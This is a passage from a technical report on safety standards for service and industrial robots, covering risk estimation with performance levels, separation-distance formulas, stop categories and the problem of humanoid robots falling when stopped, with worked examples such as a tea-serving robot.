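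Menon reports an experiment that demonstrated a link between social credibility, engagement and safety. Some of the supporting evidence comes from quite different machines. In one study, drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it would be helpful. A designer would still have to find the threshold for a particular user, who may be forgetful or hard of hearing.

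Other harms are outside the scope of ISO 13482. BS 8611, a British guide published in 2016, deals with the ethical hazards of robots. Robohub's *RoboTED* (2020), by the roboticist Alan Winfield, reports that the guide defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that the guide has 20 ethical hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction, loss of privacy, loss of trust and loss of employment.

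Winfield applies the approach to an imaginary robot teddy bear that recognises its owner's face, tells stories and lets parents listen in. One result was a new function in which the bear says it needs to sleep, presumably so that the child takes a break. Winfield acknowledges that this kind of assessment is subjective and may miss some risks.

Most of these ethical hazards aren't wrong decisions by the robot. If a teddy bear convinces a child that it loves her, it may be working as its designers intended, and any wrong decision was theirs. Loss of trust is different, because a reminder robot that nobody listens to is also a physical danger. The remedies can also conflict. Menon notes that people are more willing to switch off a robot if they see it as merely a device, which gives designers a reason to make it seem like a social being. But BS 8611 lists anthropomorphisation, or treating a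 machine as if it were human, as a hazard.

Fosch Villaronga argues that safety standards for these robots concentrate on physical interaction and don't fully cover matters such as isolation or the legal transactions a robot might make online. A servant robot that empties its owner's bank account by ordering the wrong goods has made a wrong decision, but clause 5.12 would hardly apply because nobody is hurt. The 2014 edition does protect property where appropriate, but this probably means physical property such as furniture, not savings.

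### A goal without a method

Clause 5.12 sets a goal but gives designers little idea of when they have met it. Fosch Villaronga objects that it doesn't specify which risks are acceptable or who decides. ISO's 2019 guidelines partly answer the second point by leaving the judgment to the manufacturer, but this isn't very reassuring because the manufacturer also wants to sell the robot. Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga complain more broadly that developers may find it hard to follow rules that weren't written for a particular technology. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) finds very little regulation designed for autonomous robots, although home assistants will have to make many non-trivial decisions.

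In ISO's defence, the standard has to cover very different robots. An exoskeleton decides when to support a step and a servant robot decides which glass to pick up, so no single error rate would suit both. ISO explains in the introduction that not every hazard applies to every robot and that the level of risk varies between robots, so protective measures can differ from those in the text. A risk assessment of the particular robot has to supply what the standard leaves out. Numbers were also scarce for more familiar hazards. ISO notes that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions existed in 2014.

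This is a good reason not to set one limit for all robots, but a weaker reason for saying so little about method. Type C standards are meant to give detailed requirements, and ISO wrote eight pages on motion for the same mixture of robots. Separate standards for separate types of robot would allow more detail. In 2017, Jacobs thought the revision would most likely split ISO 13482 this way. The 2024 draft is still a single document. Wearable robots get their own chapter, but the clause on decisions remains among the general requirements.

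For now, each manufacturer has to turn the goal into something people can check. *Physical AI* recommends defining the harmful events, their causes, the signals that reveal them and, where applicable, measurable limits. For the carrier, the rule might be to stay below walking pace until the seat sensor, belt switch and camera have agreed for two seconds. An inspector could test whether the carrier follows this rule, but the manufacturer has to justify the choice of two seconds.

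## How risk is estimated and where autonomy enters the estimate

To justify a two-second wait, a manufacturer must estimate the risk that the wait should reduce. Under ISO 12100, this estimate combines the severity of the possible harm with its probability. The probability depends on how often and how long people are near the hazard (their exposure), how likely a hazardous event is, and whether anyone could still avoid or limit the harm.

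Suppose a delivery robot drives along a hospital corridor. Severity depends on the robot's speed, weight and shape, and on whom it hits. Tsymbal and Svirzhevskyi cite figures for a collision at 3.1 metres per second, roughly the speed of a jogger. A child has a 50% risk of serious injury to the chest, 20% to the neck and 14% to the head. An adult has a 33% risk of a broken lower leg. Exposure depends on how many people use the corridor and how long they stay there. The hazardous event could be the robot turning into someone's path. Avoidance depends on whether that person notices in time and has room to step aside.

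Designers can count the people in a corridor and get a brake's failure data from its manufacturer, but they have no similar data on how often a robot will misjudge whether a patient is about to step out of a doorway.

### From risk to performance level

If the designer chooses a safety function as the protective measure, such as a monitored speed limit, the risk also determines how reliable that function must be. ISO 13849-1, a type B standard on the safety-related parts of control systems, defines five grades of reliability, called performance levels (PL) a to e. These apply to foreseeable conditions, according to BSI's *Reducing the health and safety risks of machinery*. IEC 62061 has a similar scope but uses safety integrity levels (SIL). Designers can use either standard, according to Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026).

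An annex to ISO 13849-1 contains a risk graph for finding the required level when no type C standard sets one. The designer imagines the machine without the safety function and makes three choices, which the sensor manufacturer SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)* lists:

- **Severity:** S1 is a slight, normally reversible injury. S2 is a serious, normally irreversible injury or death.
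- **Exposure:** F1 means seldom or for a short time. F2 means frequently, continuously or for a long time.
- **Avoidance:** P1 means that a person can avoid or limit the harm under specific conditions. P2 means that this is scarcely possible.

The three choices lead to the levels in the table. The failure rates come from Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024), which uses the 2016 European edition.

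| Required level | Choices that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | S1 F1 P1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours (14 months) |
| PL b | S1 F1 P2 or S1 F2 P1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| PL c | S1 F2 P2 or S2 F1 P1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours (38 years) |
| PL d | S2 F1 P2 or S2 F2 P1 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
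| PL e | S2 F2 P2 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

The current edition dates from 2023. DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the German statutory accident insurers' guide to the changes, reports that the hourly rate was renamed but not technically changed, so these boundaries should still hold.

A dangerous failure doesn't always cause an accident. If the speed limit fails, the robot can go too fast, but it injures somebody only if it also hits them. The levels also don't account for how many robots are in use. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night, each barely meeting PL d, would have a dangerous failure about every six weeks.

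Severity affects the result most. Changing it from S1 to S2 raises the required level by two steps, while changing exposure or avoidance raises it by one.

The graph has no branch for the probability of the hazardous event. DGUV explains that designers normally assume a probability of 100%. If they can show that the event is unlikely, they may lower the required level by one step, and as of the 2023 edition they are expected to justify and document this. However, that edition no longer describes how to determine the probability, and ISO 12100 offers little help, so DGUV can only refer designers to the previous edition.

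### How autonomy affects the estimate

None of the three choices is about autonomy. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 doesn't give autonomy its own heading either. Its clauses on estimating risk cover severity, probability of occurrence and possibility of avoidance, and a robot's autonomy affects the estimate only if it changes one of these.

Autonomy can make hazardous events harder to predict. ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), a technical report on machine learning, compares a driverless factory truck that follows fixed routes, mostly separated from its surroundings, with one that uses AI to choose its route and speed. ISO warns that the second truck may drive faster, accelerate harder, change direction suddenly and enter areas without enough clearance.

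This unpredictability makes almost no difference in the risk graph. Designers already assume that the hazardous event will happen, so an erratic truck and a steady one get the same required level if everything else is equal. This spares designers from guessing how often the AI will choose badly, but it also gives a manufacturer little credit, at most one step, for improving the AI's choices. Even that step would be circular if the robot's decision were itself the safety function, because the manufacturer would be citing the decision's reliability to justify requiring less reliability from it.

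Autonomy can also raise exposure. ISO's second truck drives past workplaces where people come and go at random, so the designer can no longer specify when they will meet it. A robot that needs no attendant can work longer hours and serve more people. But a robot that cleans an empty office at night exposes almost nobody, and an arm that loads a lathe keeps the worker's hands away from the lathe.

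When a robot works unattended, there is no attendant to step in. A nurse walking beside a delivery robot, for example, can press the stop button or pull a patient out of the way. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 lists five factors for judging whether people can avoid a hazard. According to DGUV, any one of three can justify P2 by itself: the hazardous situation arises too fast, there is no room to escape, or people can hardly perceive the danger. The other two, whether skilled staff use the machine and how complex it is to operate, count only when combined with other unfavourable factors.

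The nurse fits poorly into this list because the three strong factors mainly describe the situation of the person in danger. If patients can see the robot coming and have room to move, a designer could send it out alone and still choose P1. P1 seems too lenient when some patients are asleep or confused. Autonomy can also improve avoidance, for instance if the robot notices a patient and brakes faster than a nurse could react.

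### A robot that serves hot drinks

A servant robot might bring tea to a frail woman in an armchair. Before it lets go of the cup, it has to decide whether she is awake, sitting upright and holding the handle firmly. If it decides wrongly, the tea spills in her lap.

Freshly made tea can cause deep burns that leave scars, and an old person may die of them, so the severity is S2. The woman has four drinks a day and each handover takes half a minute, so her exposure is F1. The tea soaks through her clothes in a second and she cannot jump up, so avoidance is P2. The function that holds back the cup therefore requires PL d.

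Now the designer serves the tea at 45 °C, in a cup with a lid that lets out only a sip at a time. A spill would be unpleasant but would hardly cause a lasting injury, which makes the severity S1. Exposure and avoidance don't change, since the woman still cannot jump up. The required level drops two steps to PL b, whose upper limit allows ten times as many dangerous failures. The robot is no better at judging whether she is ready, but its judgment matters less. (She may also dislike lukewarm tea, and if she drinks too little because of it, the designer has replaced one risk with another.)

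Exposure changes if the robot works alone in a care home with 40 residents. It makes 160 handovers a day, and somebody is within reach of hot tea for 80 minutes in total. Whether the same person or a different one is exposed each time makes little difference to the risk, as with a lift. If the designer therefore chooses F2, the ordinary cup requires PL e and the safer cup PL c.

These levels can be translated into error rates for the robot's decisions. With a single user, the robot makes one handover every six hours on average. If it misjudges one handover in 1,000, it makes a dangerous mistake every 6,000 hours on average, which is worse than even PL a allows. To meet the upper limit of PL d, it could misjudge no more than one handover in about 167,000. For PL b, the limit would be one in about 17,000.

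This calculation is only an illustration, because the hourly rates were not meant for errors of judgment. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, distinguish random failures, whose probability engineers can estimate, from systematic failures, such as mistakes in planning and specification. Engineers can remove a systematic failure only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate the machine. If a robot mistakes a dozing woman for an attentive one, the failure is systematic, because replacing the camera with another of the same type would not prevent it.

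ISO 13849-1 requires designers to consider systematic failures, and its measures for software become stricter as the required performance level (PL) rises. Hauke and colleagues stress that designers can never fully rule out such failures and must also control their effects. But DGUV notes that the standard's clause on software has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. A robot's electronics could therefore meet PL d even if the robot is bad at recognising when someone is ready for a cup of tea.

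Other methods of estimating risk lead to a similar result. Tsymbal and Svirzhevskyi score severity from 1 to 3 and multiply it by a sum of points for exposure, the hazardous event and avoidance. For the ordinary cup, one might give:

- 2 for severity, because the burn would be serious
- 0 for exposure, which is short and infrequent
- 1 for the hazardous event, because nobody has shown the robot to be reliable
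- 6 for avoidance, because the harm is immediate, the woman can't limit it and she knows little about the robot or its warning signs

The result is 2 × 7 = 14, a moderate risk. If the designer shows that the robot is reliable, the score falls to 12, which is still moderate. If the designer changes the cup instead, the score falls to 7, a minimal risk. The scheme is crude, since a robot gets the same one point whether it is wrong once in ten times or once in 10,000. But like the risk graph, it lowers the risk much more for a safer cup than for a better decision.

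### Tiers based on mass, force and speed

For industrial robots, ISO has turned physical limits into two tiers. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required PL d for the safety functions of every robot, however small. The 2025 edition sorts robots into Class I and Class II. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, list three conditions for Class I, all of which a robot must meet:

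- The moving parts of the arm have a mass of 10 kg or less.
- The arm can exert a force of 50 N or less, about the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes.
- The tip of the arm, where the tool is attached, can move at 250 mm per second or less.

All other robots belong to Class II. Safety functions in Class I need at least PL b. In Class II they need PL d, either with a two-channel architecture that tolerates a single fault or with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to be in Class II.

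The limits apply to what the arm could do with no safety function restricting it. An arm that could move at one metre per second is in Class II even if software holds it to 250 mm per second, because the software might fail. If the arm stands on a moving base, the base's mass counts towards the 10 kg limit, so most mobile robots will be in Class II.

The force limit is based on research at the University of Mainz, where 50 N was below the pain threshold for every body part studied. Ferraro and colleagues point out that one passage of the standard applies the force to a contact area of at least 0.5 cm², but another applies it to at least 1 cm². The same 50 N produces twice as much pressure on the smaller area, and they would like ISO to clarify which area applies.

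A robot's autonomy does not affect its class. A light, slow arm that uses AI to decide what to pick up can be in Class I, while a heavy arm that repeats one fixed movement is in Class II. An inspector can check the class by measuring the robot's weight, force and speed, without knowing anything about its software. If the motors are too weak to exceed the limits, no later update to the AI can change the class.

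But the classes cover only harm from the arm's own movement and force, not, for example, burns from a hot bolt in its gripper or harm from tablets it puts into the wrong box. Ferraro and colleagues warn that a high-risk application may need PL c or higher, in which case the company installing the robot has to add safety functions or improve the existing ones.

The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 attaches its requirements to safety functions. Annex C, which is binding, covers the performance required of these functions, and Annex D gives an example of how to derive a level from the risk parameters. ISO's free preview of the draft shows only the titles of these annexes, so this report cannot give the levels. ISO's 2019 guidelines on the current edition work through two mobile servant robots, one high-risk and one low-risk, so robots of the same type can need quite different safety functions.

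### Whether the method is enough for machine learning

ISO/TR 22100-5 concludes that the existing risk assessment method can "completely" address the risks of AI in machinery, as long as the manufacturer specifies the intended use and the limits of use. If this is right, robots that learn don't need a new kind of risk assessment.

Two of ISO's examples show why this is plausible. One is a weed sprayer that recognises plants with cameras and decides how much herbicide each nozzle releases. The other is a laser cutter that learns to lift metal parts out of a sheet, using more than 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins. Both machines make too many choices for anyone to list in advance. But the sprayer's driver sits in a protected cab, and guards keep people away from the cutting table, so ISO sees no additional hazard from the AI.

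The driverless truck is harder because it moves among people. ISO lists the same hazard for the fixed-route truck and the AI truck, a collision with a person or an obstacle, but the protective measures differ. Guards along the route no longer work for the AI truck, so it needs sensors that detect people and make it slow down, stop or take another route. The designer can also limit its speed so that contact does no harm. These measures work on any route inside the permitted area, so nobody has to predict the truck's routes.

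By contrast, a servant robot in a kitchen could put a tea towel on a hot hob, mix two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas, or serve a nut cake to a guest with an allergy. If its behaviour can't be listed in advance, the method fails at the second step, where the designer identifies hazards and hazardous situations. The later steps can't make up for this, because designers don't estimate the risk of a situation they haven't listed, and their protective measures cover it only by luck.

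Estimation, the third step, is a smaller problem than entries missing from the list. Once the tea towel is on the list, the designer doesn't need to know how likely the robot is to put it on the hob. The designer can assume that it eventually will, and work out the severity, exposure and avoidance from there.

A designer can often make the list of hazards in the second step manageable again by tightening the limits set on the machine in the first. The designer might restrict the robot to 30 approved objects and keep it out of the cleaning cupboard and away from the hob. These limits also reduce what the robot can do.

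ISO's claim holds for a robot restricted in this way, but partly by definition, since the report covers only such machines. The report also excludes safety systems that use AI, such as sensors. If the truck recognises people with a learned vision system, the report does not cover the measure that protects them. EU lawmakers apparently saw a need for more rules, since Lundteigen lists autonomous machines and the safe use of AI among the subjects of new provisions in the Machinery Regulation.

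### Finding hazards when nothing is broken

Better methods for the second step can reduce the number of missing entries. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method, analysts go through a machine part by part and consider how each could fail. For the tea robot, they would find that the camera could die or the gripper could slip. They would easily miss the handover to a sleeping woman, because every part works during the handover.

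System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), applied above to a person carrier, starts with commands instead. For the tea robot, the most important command is to open the gripper. The gripper may stay closed while the woman pulls at the cup. It may open while she is asleep, before her fingers have closed, or so late that she jerks the cup free. It may also open only partway, so that the handle catches. These failures can happen without a broken part. The robot might mistake the weight of a resting hand for a grip, or a carer might reach for the cup at the same moment. Each cause suggests a design rule, such as keeping the gripper closed until it has detected a steady upward pull for one second.

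An environmental survey starts with a list of what is in the robot's surroundings, such as a rug, a cat, a visiting grandchild and an oxygen bottle. The analyst considers how each could affect the robot or be affected by it, even if it has nothing to do with serving tea. This could reveal that the cat likes to jump onto the tray, which an analysis of the robot's commands might miss.

Past accidents don't yet show how much STPA and environmental surveys would help. Tsymbal and Svirzhevskyi cite research in which most accidents with mobile servant robots were collisions caused by errors or sensor malfunctions, which suggests that checking components is still worthwhile. However, robots that have made few difficult decisions can't have had many accidents caused by bad ones. Both methods add entries to the list but provide no probabilities, so the designer still has to estimate the severity,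 exposure and avoidance for each entry.

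## Separation distances and safe stopping

A designer can prevent many of a robot's wrong choices from injuring anyone without knowing what they are, even though nobody can list them all. The designer can keep people out of the robot's reach, or let them come close but stop the robot before it touches them. Where contact is part of the job, the designer can limit how hard the robot presses.

### Fences and gates

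A fence around a robot arm has a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the arm when somebody opens the gate. The worker keeps walking while the arm slows down, so the gate must be far enough away for the arm to stop before the worker reaches it. ISO 13855, a type B standard on where to place safeguards, has a formula for this distance, which the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics gives as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. K is the speed at which a person or hand approaches, T is the time from detection to standstill, DDS allows for how far somebody can reach past the safeguard, and Z is an extra margin. S must be at least 10 cm. If a hand moves at 2 m/s and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, K × T alone is 80 cm.

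The formula has no term for the robot's own movement, presumably because the designer measures from the edge of the space the arm can reach. The arm may go anywhere inside that space. An arm that repeats one weld therefore needs the same fence as an arm that uses AI to choose its next move, provided they have the same reach and stopping time.

A fence also holds people back and, if it is strong enough, catches a part that flies out of the gripper. A light curtain or laser scanner only detects people, so the arm must still stop in time, and neither device can catch flying parts.

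### Speed and separation monitoring

Fences don't work for a robot that drives around a building, and they get in the way when a worker has to fetch parts from a robot every few minutes. Speed and separation monitoring lets people and robots share a floor. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, who helped draft this part of ISO/TS 15066, describe it as preventing contact with a moving robot by limiting its speed and keeping it far enough away.

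*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field around the arm. The arm runs at its normal speed while the warning field is empty. When somebody enters the warning field, the arm's speed falls in proportion to their distance from the protective field, and the arm stops if they reach it. If the protective field ends 1.1 m from the arm and the warning field ends at 2.1 m, the arm runs at half speed when a person is 1.6 m away.

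The inner boundary depends on the protective separation distance. Certifico, an Italian information service on product safety, reproduces the definition from ISO/TS 15066: the "shortest permissible distance" between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace. The formula is:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new standards clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They report that the formulas for separation distance are now in Annex L, a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025.

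Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace that engineers commonly assume, and the robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds.

| Term | What it allows for | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
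| Sr | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Ss | The robot's movement while it brakes | 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion, or how far a body part can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.10 m |
| Zd + Zr | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Assumed | 0.10 m |
| S | Total | | 1.09 m |

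The braking distance is half of speed times time because the robot's average speed while braking evenly is half its starting speed.

The person covers more than half of the total, and the robot only 25 cm. Slowing the robot still helps a lot, because a slower robot stops sooner and the person has less time to walk. At 0.5 m/s with the same braking force, the robot stops in 0.15 seconds and the total falls by 40 cm to 0.69 m. The person's shorter walk accounts for 24 cm of that reduction.

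The assumed walking speed matters just as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a small arm moving at 0.3 m/s and, given the size of the workspace, assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 m/s. With the paper's other figures and braking at a constant rate, the formula gives a separation distance of about 35 cm. Raising the person's speed to 1.6 m/s would increase this to about 53 cm for the same robot.

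The monitoring system also has to account for people it can't see. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), from the vendor Veo Robotics, explains that the system must keep the robot at the separation distance from any hidden space that a person could occupy. If a stack of pallets blocks the sensor's view, the system must therefore treat the space behind it as occupied.

These worst-case assumptions slow production. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, object that standard systems assume a constant walking speed and so halt the robot unnecessarily, for example when someone is already slowing down. They add the person's measured acceleration and predict the smallest gap that would occur during a worst-case stop. The controller may choose only movements that keep this gap large enough. They tested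 two versions on an industrial arm, and one strayed 63% less from its planned path than the other. Allowing a smaller distance makes safety depend on a prediction about the person, who may speed up again.

### Limits on force and pressure

Some jobs require touch, such as when a worker guides a robot arm by hand or a servant robot hands somebody a cup. ISO then permits contact but limits its force and pressure, a method known as power and force limiting.

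The limits depend on the type of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part against something, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, it strikes a body part that is free to recoil. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard gives limits for both types in 29 body regions, taken from the pain thresholds in ISO/TS 15066. The annex with these values is not binding, but the main text refers to it and requires the company installing the robot to measure forces and pressures. ISO also requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head.

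Force alone is a poor guide to injury. An arm pushing with 100 N exerts a pressure of 10 N/cm² through a 10 cm² pad, but 1,000 N/cm² through a 0.1 cm² screwdriver tip. ISO's risk-reduction measures therefore include rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft covers. The limits also restrict how fast the robot can work, so Hartmann and colleagues expect that faster applications will often do better with separation.

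ISO advises manufacturers of personal care robots to distinguish intended from unintended contact. Intended contact should not cause pain or discomfort, and the robot needs a controlled way to start and end it. The robot should avoid unintended contact, such as a collision, altogether.

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 apply to people who are deliberately working with a robot. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report for the Humanoid Study Group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) warn against applying them to any mobile robot that might bump into someone, because accidental contact with bystanders is a different risk and needs its own assessment. An old man in a corridor, unlike a worker at a bench, doesn't expect a robot to touch him and may fall over from surprise.

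### What a learned planner changes

No term in the distance formula depends on the robot's goal. Suppose a factory replaces an arm's fixed program with a learned planner, which may move the arm along paths no engineer foresaw, and sometimes straight at a worker. The distance is still 1.09 m as long as the arm never exceeds 1.0 m/s and always stops within 0.3 seconds of starting to brake. If the planner makes bad choices, the arm will stop more often and get less done, but it won't hit anybody.

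This depends on using the arm's highest possible speed towards the person. Using the planner's reported speed and direction instead gives a shorter distance, but its reliability then depends on how accurate the report is.

The planner can also affect the stopping time, because a heavily loaded or fully extended arm is harder to stop. If the planner has the arm pick up a heavier part and the braking time rises from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the necessary distance grows to 1.51 m, and a protective field set for 1.09 m is 42 cm too small. Designers can avoid this by using the arm's longest possible stopping time in the calculation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, manufacturers must measure stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension. The 2025 edition adds safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time or distance, and manufacturers are exempt from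 these measurements if the robot has them. The risk estimate determines how reliable the monitoring must be.

### Harm that distance does not prevent

Separation monitoring protects people from being hit by the robot. It works less well for what the robot holds, drops or changes.

Suppose the planner has the robot pick up a pipe that sticks out one metre beyond the gripper. Under ISO's definition, the pipe is a moving hazardous part, so the separation distance is measured from its far end. A scanner system that calculates from the arm alone would leave only 9 cm between the pipe and the worker. The designer has to include the longest object the robot can pick up in the calculation, or prevent the robot from picking up long objects.

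A sharp tool causes a different problem, because it can cut someone who walks into it even when the robot is standing still. The formula ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time a person reaches it. Force limits don't help much either, because a blade concentrates a small force on a tiny area. A designer could fit a cover that closes over the blade whenever the arm stops.

A dropped load can travel further than the arm that carried it. A steel drum can roll across the floor long after the arm has stopped, and a hard stop may shake the drum loose in the first place. The formula has no term for the movement of a dropped load. A solid fence would stop the drum, and a gripper that stays closed without power makes a drop less likely.

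Finally, the robot may cause harm through a third object. It could stack boxes so badly that the pile falls on somebody an hour later, or leave a crate in front of a fire exit. The robot may be at the other end of the building when the harm occurs, so keeping it away from people would not have prevented it. The harm comes from what the robot decided to do with the object, so the designer has to limit which objects it may handle and where it may put them, or check the result.

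### Kinds of stop

Separation monitoring, like most other safeguards, ends in a stop. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. Its free preview gives only the clause headings, so the explanations here follow general practice for machinery. A person triggers an emergency stop when something has gone wrong, usually by hitting a red button. A safeguard, such as a scanner or a gate switch, triggers a protective stop automatically. A normal stop is part of everyday operation, for example at the end of a shift.

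IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

- **Category 0:** The control system cuts power to the motors at once. The brakes engage and the arm comes to rest wherever they hold it.
- **Category 1:** The motors brake the arm in a controlled way, and the control system cuts the power once the arm has stopped.
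- **Category 2:** The motors brake the arm in the same way, but the power stays on and the motors hold the arm in position.

Cutting the power immediately is the simplest method and depends on the fewest working parts, but the arm may leave its planned path as it slows. A controlled stop keeps the arm on its path but needs the control system to work for another fraction of a second. An emergency stop has to end with the power off, so it can't be category 2. Category 2 suits a worker who steps in for a few seconds many times a day, because the arm can resume without powering up again. Category 2 also needs a safety function called monitored standstill, which checks that the arm stays still.

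A robot arm can still hurt someone when its power is off. Gravity can pull it down, so the 2025 edition requires the manufacturer to ensure the arm holds a safe position if the power fails, as Hartmann and colleagues report. An arm that has pinned someone's hand against a table may keep pressing after it stops. ISO has a clause on moving the robot without drive power, presumably so that others can free anyone trapped.

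### Preventing an unexpected restart

A stopped robot becomes dangerous again when it restarts, especially if someone is inside the cell. If a worker walks in through the gate to clear a jam and a colleague closes it behind him, the gate switch signals that everything is in order. An arm that then restarted by itself could hit the worker.

A restart interlock prevents this by keeping the arm still after a stop until someone deliberately resets the system, normally from where they can see that the cell is empty. Closing the gate or releasing the emergency button must not start the arm. Hartmann and colleagues list this interlock among the functions that the 2011 edition of Part 1 lacked, and ISO illustrates in an annex how to implement it.

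Separation monitoring is less strict. According to *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot can resume automatically once the person has moved away and restored the protective distance. This is consistent with the ban on unexpected restarts because a scanner that covers the whole area continuously detects whether anyone is there, while a switch on a gate detects only that the gate is closed. The planner does not decide that it is safe to continue in either case.

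### Slowing down instead of stopping

Machinery designers usually treat standstill as the safe state, the condition a machine goes to when something is wrong. Personal care robots move among people without guards, so their protective devices travel with them, and somebody is nearly always close by. In its guidelines, ISO accepts other ways for these robots to reach a safe state besides a protective stop. They can adjust their speed to the distance and relative speed of people and obstacles, or steer around them.

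A delivery robot that stops whenever a visitor comes within a metre would hardly get down a hospital corridor. It might also block a doorway when nurses need to push a bed through. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by a vendor, similarly argues that humanoid robots should slow down, reroute or pause in proportion to the danger instead of always making a full emergency stop.

Slowing down keeps most of the advantages of a stop. The robot needs only a measured distance and a rule that converts it into a speed limit, and an engineer can test both. Steering around someone is harder because the robot has to choose a side. If it swerves left to avoid a visitor and hits a child sitting on the floor, it has made a wrong decision while carrying out a protective measure. A designer can reduce this risk by letting the robot steer only when it is moving slowly enough to stop for whatever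 it meets.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. If someone presses an emergency button that cuts the power, the robot may fall on them.

Current humanoids average 163 cm and 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller. If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, many times faster than a cautious robot arm moves. Locking the joints doesn't reliably prevent a fall, because the locked pose may be unstable. Prather and Keller say that standards for particular kinds of robot are mostly written for robots whose base is fixed to the floor or stable by itself. Most safety standards also require that a stop introduce no new hazards, which is hard if the robot has to swing an arm or take another step to avoid falling.

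The separation distance has to allow for the fall. If the robot in the earlier example is a 163 cm humanoid that reacts within 0.1 seconds and then takes one second to hit the floor, the person can walk 1.76 m before it lands. The robot moves 0.10 m before it starts to fall, and its body reaches 1.63 m. Adding the same 0.20 m for intrusion and errors gives a distance of about 3.7 m, instead of 1.09 m. This is a rough estimate, but few workplaces could keep everyone that far from a robot that is supposed to work beside them.

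Prather and Keller sketch another solution. When somebody comes close, the robot stops with both feet on the ground, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person. The protected area around it could have a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its speed and direction. They offer this as an illustration, not a proposed requirement. They also mention physical measures such as soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags and, in hazardous areas, an overhead frame. These don't depend on the robot choosing the right pose, although an airbag has to inflate in time.

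Keeping people away also conflicts with the purpose of a humanoid. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise explains that wheeled mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding things and stopping when a person gets too close. A humanoid must touch things to be useful, so it can't follow a rule against all contact.

Balance control becomes part of the safety system, but performance levels, which limit dangerous failures per hour, are a poor measure of it. A robot's balance depends on the floor, the load and how hard somebody bumps into it, so it can fall even when every part is working. Prather and Keller therefore prefer to measure how often the robot succeeds in a given situation. They recommend that standards bodies develop tests such as walking on uneven ground, carrying loads and recovering from a push, and then set minimum results for safety.

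### The standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025. DIN lists a project, begun on 9 January 2026, to adopt the standard in Europe. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its committee on a first draft. A draft for public comment and a final draft would normally follow, so manufacturers can't yet rely on the standard.

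ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The draft deals with the robot itself, and a second part will deal with installing it in a workplace. ISO's separate draft for other industrial mobile robots excludes balancing robots.

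ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For humanoids that help in homes, ISO refers to standards such as ISO 13482. The current edition of that standard tells manufacturers to minimise the danger of overturning or falling, but Prather and Keller note that it relies on stability tests for wheelchairs and doesn't address robots that balance themselves. The standard's 2024 draft has clauses on stability control and on instability during travel, under load and in collisions. A fall could do the most harm in a home, because a toddler can't recognise the danger or get out of the way.

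### Stops that require a decision

Prather and Keller suggest classifying robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- **Level 0:** The robot cuts power to everything at once.
- **Level 1:** It applies brakes to absorb the energy of its movement.
- **Level 2:** It curls up to make itself smaller and to cover dangerous parts, whatever is around it.
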